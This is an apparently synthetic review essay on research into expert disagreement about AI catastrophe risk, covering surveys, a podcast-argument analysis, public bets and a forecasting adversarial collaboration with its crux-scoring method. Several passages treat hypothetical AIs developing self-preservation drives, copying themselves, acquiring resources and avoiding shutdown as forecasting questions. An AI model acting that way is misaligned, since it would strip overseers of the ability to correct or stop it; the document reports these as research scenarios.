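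Interviewees also disagreed about what the first human-level AI would look like. Seven expected something close to the language models of the time, with some additions, while four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, one of the four, said that even if Google could hire an unlimited number of graduates, it could not automate the whole company with them, because it would run out of people to supervise them. He suggested that language models could likewise reach human level without transforming the economy. Someone who thinks AI systems could also do the supervising will not be convinced, so the example identifies a more specific disagreement than whether language models will "scale".

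McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone, so his numbers can't be read as votes. "Seven people held this view" means only that at least seven did and thought it worth mentioning. He concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might infer. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, a 2026 survey of forum readers and a panel of 15 alignment researchers, began from the similar observation that people had very different impressions of where the alignment community stood.

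### Unfamiliar or unpersuaded?

If researchers doubt the danger mainly because they don't know the arguments, explaining those arguments should help. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, tested this idea on 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field used a language model to extract objections from 42 of Gates's transcripts and turned them into nine statements for people to agree or disagree with.

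Field found that beliefs tended to cluster into two views. People with the "controllable tool" view thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks were overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

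These are tendencies, though, not two separate camps. Before doing any reading, 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks were overstated. The figures add up to 120 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final goals are. (Gates's incentives argument is an example.) In the detailed results, 63 percent had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 37 percent knew at least a little about it. The survey's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

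People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. It could also be that people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the survey. Gates's interviews are evidence against unfamiliarity as the main explanation, because 30 of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument had never heard of AI alignment before.

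The survey also included an experiment in which Field randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was not statistically significant, and the readings had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. The readings also took less than five minutes. Gates spent most of an hour with each person but had no comparison group. A trial that randomly assigned researchers to a long conversation would be a much better test than either.

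### Causes, forecasts and values

If people disagree about AI risk because they want different things, more evidence will not make them agree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement by studying 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, technologists and others. The episodes date from April 2018 to March 2026.

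Their method uses language models to reconstruct each speaker's reasoning. Two models separately extract the speaker's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third compares the results and produces a final version. The models label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement, and add premises the speaker seems to assume without stating. They then compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find conflicts. A conflict counts as a "root" if it would remain after the others were settled. This is similar to a double crux, except that neither speaker has confirmed that settling it would change their mind.

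The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, a question that was also central to the AI Impacts interviews. They also disagree about whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one, and Yampolskiy responds that there is no second chance after an existential disaster.

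For existential risk as a whole, the models compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. If conflicts were distributed randomly across premises, the two columns below would match.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

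Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root conflicts, values for about a ninth, and definitions for the rest. The models compared more than 9,000 pairs of arguments, but these pairs reuse the same 193 conclusions, so the effective sample is much smaller. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics, and conflicts over values were still rarer than expected by chance.

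Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. The result also depends on how the models classified each conflict, and some of the categories overlap. For example, the models labelled the question of whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to unrecoverable risks as factual, though it could as easily be causal or a forecast. The small share of conflicts about values doesn't depend on how the other conflicts are divided among those three categories.

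A more serious objection is that speakers often leave their values unstated. The models had to infer 42.5 percent of the value judgements, and could have missed others or inferred some incorrectly. Koçak and colleagues reply that opponents in an adversarial collaboration, who had months to bring out such differences, also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. Their method can also detect conflicts over values. In the podcast's debate about relationships with AI companions, a third of all conflicts were over values, which made up a smaller share of the premises. The difference was not statistically significant, however, because there were so few conclusions to compare.

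The choice of question also limits how much people's values can show up in their answers. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a debate over whether AI will cause it tends to focus on causes and forecasts. But two people who both put the risk at 5 percent could still disagree about whether to accept it in order to cure diseases sooner.

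## Putting the two sides together: public dialogues and an adversarial collaboration

Koçak and colleagues had to compare separate podcast episodes to infer where two speakers disagreed. Opponents who talk to each other can correct such inferences and say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

### A bet about a mathematics contest

In late 2021, MIRI published conversations about AI progress between Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its co-founders, and several people who disagreed with him. One was Paul Christiano, whom AI Impacts had interviewed as a relative optimist. Christiano expected AI to improve through many modest innovations, while Yudkowsky thought a single discovery could produce a large jump. In one transcript, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked why the modest size of most past innovations should count against a jump, since an algorithm that can do science as well as a person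 could be within reach regardless of how small other innovations have been.

The two men struggled to find a bet on which their predictions differed. Yudkowsky said it was hard to find non-obvious predictions that he was more than 75 percent sure of. They settled on whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school pupils. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 percent chance and Christiano gave it 8 percent. Christiano later explained, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had first said less than 4 percent and raised his estimate after looking at problems and medal cutoffs.

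He set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The stake was one "bit" of credibility, because a gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figures (16%) as on Christiano's (8%), and log₂(16/8) = 1. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if an AI won gold. If none did, the ratio would be 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour, so observers would learn much less.

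In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky essentially won, though the wording left some room for dispute. The two men had mentioned both the end of 2025 and the 2025 contest as deadlines. The market would resolve to yes only if one of them acknowledged an AI's success.

Three years before the result, Christiano wrote that an Olympiad win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40 percent. That was a prediction of how he would react, so it doesn't show that he changed his mind in 2025. Yudkowsky had less reason to change his, since he had thought a win more likely. He had also doubted in advance that a win would count against Christiano's view, because Christiano could attribute it to larger models. The medals are good evidence that progress was fast, but much weaker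 evidence that it comes in jumps.

### Three forecasts for one milestone

*AI Timelines* is a three-hour written discussion from November 2023 between three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject. Habryka, who heads Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, led the discussion and asked when AI would be able to replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy 13 years, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch 40 years.

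Kokotajlo and Cotra both began by asking how much computing power it takes to train a sufficiently capable AI and when developers will have it. They disagreed about how quickly companies could turn new abilities into useful tools, and about what would happen once developers could no longer increase their computing power quickly by buying more of the existing supply of chips. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before that point, while Cotra thought it would probably arrive later. Habryka judged that these two disagreements explained some, but not most, of the gap between Kokotajlo and Cotra.

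Kokotajlo's estimate of the training required was also a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. He thought AI could learn long tasks, such as running a company, mostly by training on short ones. Cotra thought that would take more scale and tinkering, because the models of 2023 were poor at learning from new material in a prompt and easily confused by unusual inputs.

Erdil gave even odds that a model based on computing power captured most of what mattered. If it did, he would roughly agree with Cotra, but otherwise he saw no other clear path to human-level AI and expected a much longer wait. He also generally distrusted arguments for wild conclusions, and Kokotajlo considered that distrust a poor guide to the truth. All three shared one crux, which was whether AI would become much better at transferring skills, for example by learning one genre of video game and then quickly picking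 up another. If it did, they would all expect the milestone sooner.

By early 2025, the gap had narrowed. Cotra had moved to roughly the geometric mean of her old estimate and Kokotajlo's, which would be about 7 years instead of 13. Her main reason was that AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take people a few hours. Erdil had come down from 40 years to 30, and mentioned AI companies' revenue in particular. Kokotajlo still expected human-level AI in 2027. Cotra and Erdil said they had changed their estimates because of events, not because of anything the others had said in the dialogue. Kokotajlo has since run similar exercises with other people, who told him that writing out their own most likely scenario helped more than the discussion.

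The dialogue also tested whether people can predict how they will react to evidence. Kokotajlo described a series of stages leading to superintelligence, and the three participants said how much reaching each stage would change their forecasts. In the fourth stage, millions of people treat an AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers reportedly get twice as much done. Erdil said that reaching it would raise his probability of superintelligence within a few years from 6 to 30 percent. In 2026, Kokotajlo thought the world had roughly reached the fourth stage, though he conceded that it might still be in the third. Erdil's probability was still below 30 percent, and he concluded that he must have imagined something more impressive. The stage had been described too loosely to tell whether his prediction was wrong.

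### Eight weeks with 22 people

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid this problem by asking people to state their cruxes as forecasting questions with written criteria. In 2022 it had run a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other about extinction. Critics said the two sides had barely engaged with each other, and few of the experts could make the case for worrying.

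For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore brought together a smaller group for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. Partners had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes together.

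The study's definition of existential catastrophe is narrower than most. It covers human extinction and any collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI rules over several billion people would not count.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---:|---:|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
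| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| The same, over the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Each group's median moved towards the other's by a fifth of its starting value, but argument explains only part of this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after GPT-4's release. One said the study's discussions had made it seem more plausible that AI could take over without humanity dying out.

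Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap. The first was that the two sides didn't understand each other. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The study's summary calls this moderate evidence against misunderstanding, while its conclusion calls the evidence strong. Moderate seems fairer, because some participants said the other side still misunderstood them, and people can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

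The second explanation was that the groups expected different things by 2030. Their expectations did differ on many questions, but no single difference accounted for much of the gap.

The third explanation, that the two groups had different long-term expectations, had more support. Both groups thought very capable AI would probably arrive this century, but the median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics expected some important tasks to require people for a long time, and robots to lag behind software. They also doubted that an AI would have a reason to kill everyone, or that doing so would be easy.

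The thousand-year estimates of 40 and 30 percent look close, but the last two rows of the table use a broader definition of disaster, which also includes the loss of half the population or average well-being below 4 out of 10. Before 2100, the broader definition reduces the ratio between the two groups' estimates from over 150 to under 5, but increases the gap from about 20 percentage points to 27. The gap falls to 10 points only over the longer period, because the sceptics expect many of the same disasters but think most would happen after 2100.

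The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades. The concerned thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something smarter, since the arrival of humans had wiped out many large mammals. Sceptics also said many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned said many things would have to go right for it to survive.

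### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then forecast 33 of them in about ten minutes each, and four in about an hour each. For every question, they gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

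A good crux must have both a reasonable chance of happening and a large effect on the forecast. This limits the cruxes available to sceptics. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent cannot consistently think there is a more than 10 percent chance that they will later put it above 1 percent, because those cases alone would bring the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1 percent.

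Here is an invented example of how the study scores a crux between two people. A gives the crux event a 50 percent chance of happening, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent if it happens and 10 percent if it doesn't. B gives the event a 10 percent chance, and puts the risk at 6 percent if it happens and 0.4 percent if it doesn't. A's overall risk estimate is then 20 percent and B's is about 1 percent, a gap of 19 points. The gap would grow to 24 points if the event happened and shrink to about 10 if it didn't.

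A and B disagree about how likely the event is, so the study weights the two cases using the geometric mean of their odds. A's odds are 1 to 1 and B's are 1 to 9, so the mean is 1 to 3, or a probability of 25 percent. The expected gap is 0.25 × 24 + 0.75 × 9.6, or about 13 points.

The actual score uses a logarithmic measure, since a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18. For two probabilities a and b, the disagreement is:

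D = (a − b) × log₁₀(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

The score is today's D minus the expected D once the answer is known. For the invented pair, D is 0.27 now, 0.20 if the event happens and 0.14 if it doesn't, so the expected D is about 0.15, a reduction of 43 percent. If the event happens, D falls even though the gap in points grows, because A's risk is then only 5 times B's instead of 20 times.

The best real crux was much weaker. It was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake puts the risk at 0.2 percent and would barely change that estimate either way. Yael puts it at 22.9 percent, and would raise that to 30.5 if evaluators found these abilities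 and lower it to 19.4 if they didn't.

For this pair, the logarithmic disagreement falls by 5.35 percent. The study converts this to about 1.2 points by taking 5.35 percent of the 22.7-point gap between them. Weighting the gaps in points directly, as in the invented example, gives an expected reduction of about 1.0 point. Both reductions are small, and they come from the case where evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

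The answers to some questions would push the two sides further apart. One question asked whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent, but the median sceptic's would not change. The concerned participants thought the researchers were unlikely to do this, and would become more worried if they didn't. Each side would most readily follow people who reason as it does. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

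### How far to trust the answers

The criteria for the best crux are still loose, even though participants spent an hour on it. One reader asked whether an AI would count as avoiding shutdown if it kept spare copies of itself with several cloud companies, or whether it would have to break into secured computing clusters, which is much harder. The study leaves some disputes to expert panels. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that better wording would reduce the problem but not remove it, because people imagine different events. A worried person who is told that an AI has resisted shutdown may picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture something that meets the criteria only on a technicality.

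A second objection is that the participants were not typical. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already spent months in a tournament without being persuaded. The reply is that the study was designed to explain this disagreement, and that critics of the tournament had asked for better advocates. But the study provides little evidence about how people with moderate estimates would respond to the same discussions.

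The sceptics also spent more time on the project, a median of 80 hours compared with 31 for the concerned. Participants could choose how much to do within a suggested range, and the sceptics had extra reading and sessions with outside experts. The imbalance makes it harder to argue that the sceptics would have changed their minds if they had studied the arguments for longer. It leaves more doubt about whether the concerned spent enough time on the sceptics' case.

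The most serious problem is that people may not know what would change their minds. One question was about two successive AI disasters, the second larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant gave a 37 percent chance of catastrophe if this happened. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17 percent, lower than the forecast without the disasters, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. Concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because politicians had begun to take AI risk seriously. If these forecasts are poor guides to how people will react, the scores based on them are too.

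### Questions grown from interviews

The same institute tried another way to find informative questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The interviewee then named an event that would substantially change this estimate and had at least a 10 percent chance of happening.

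That event becomes a fork in a tree, with one branch for yes and one for no. The interviewee can add further events along a branch, assuming the earlier one has happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with deadlines and precise criteria. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will do something like freeze the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's people for over a year.

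Eight superforecasters then rated the questions by how much they expected each answer to change their estimates. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the 10 platform questions. Among questions due to be resolved by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average.

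The public questions were a fairly weak comparison, since the platforms don't choose questions for how informative they are. The best question from the trees, about AI causing mass deaths followed by an ineffective response, was 6.3 percent as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction, compared with 0.3 percent for the best public question. McCaslin and colleagues also found signs of the split between the two camps in the adversarial collaboration. Superforecasters cared most about concrete harms, while experts also found questions about alignment informative.

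### When the questions resolve

Nearly all the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration concern what happens by 2030. One was whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. Under the study's rules, a panel decides whether the key steps came from prompting an AI.

The sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned participants did, at 20 percent against 10 percent. Neither group expected it to change the risk much. The median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 percent if it happened and 0.10 percent if it didn't. The median concerned participant put it at 20 percent if it happened and 24 percent if it didn't.

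The study ended in May 2023, so it doesn't record how the participants' estimates have changed since. McCaslin and colleagues suggest going back to forecasters as their own questions begin to resolve in 2030, to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would.
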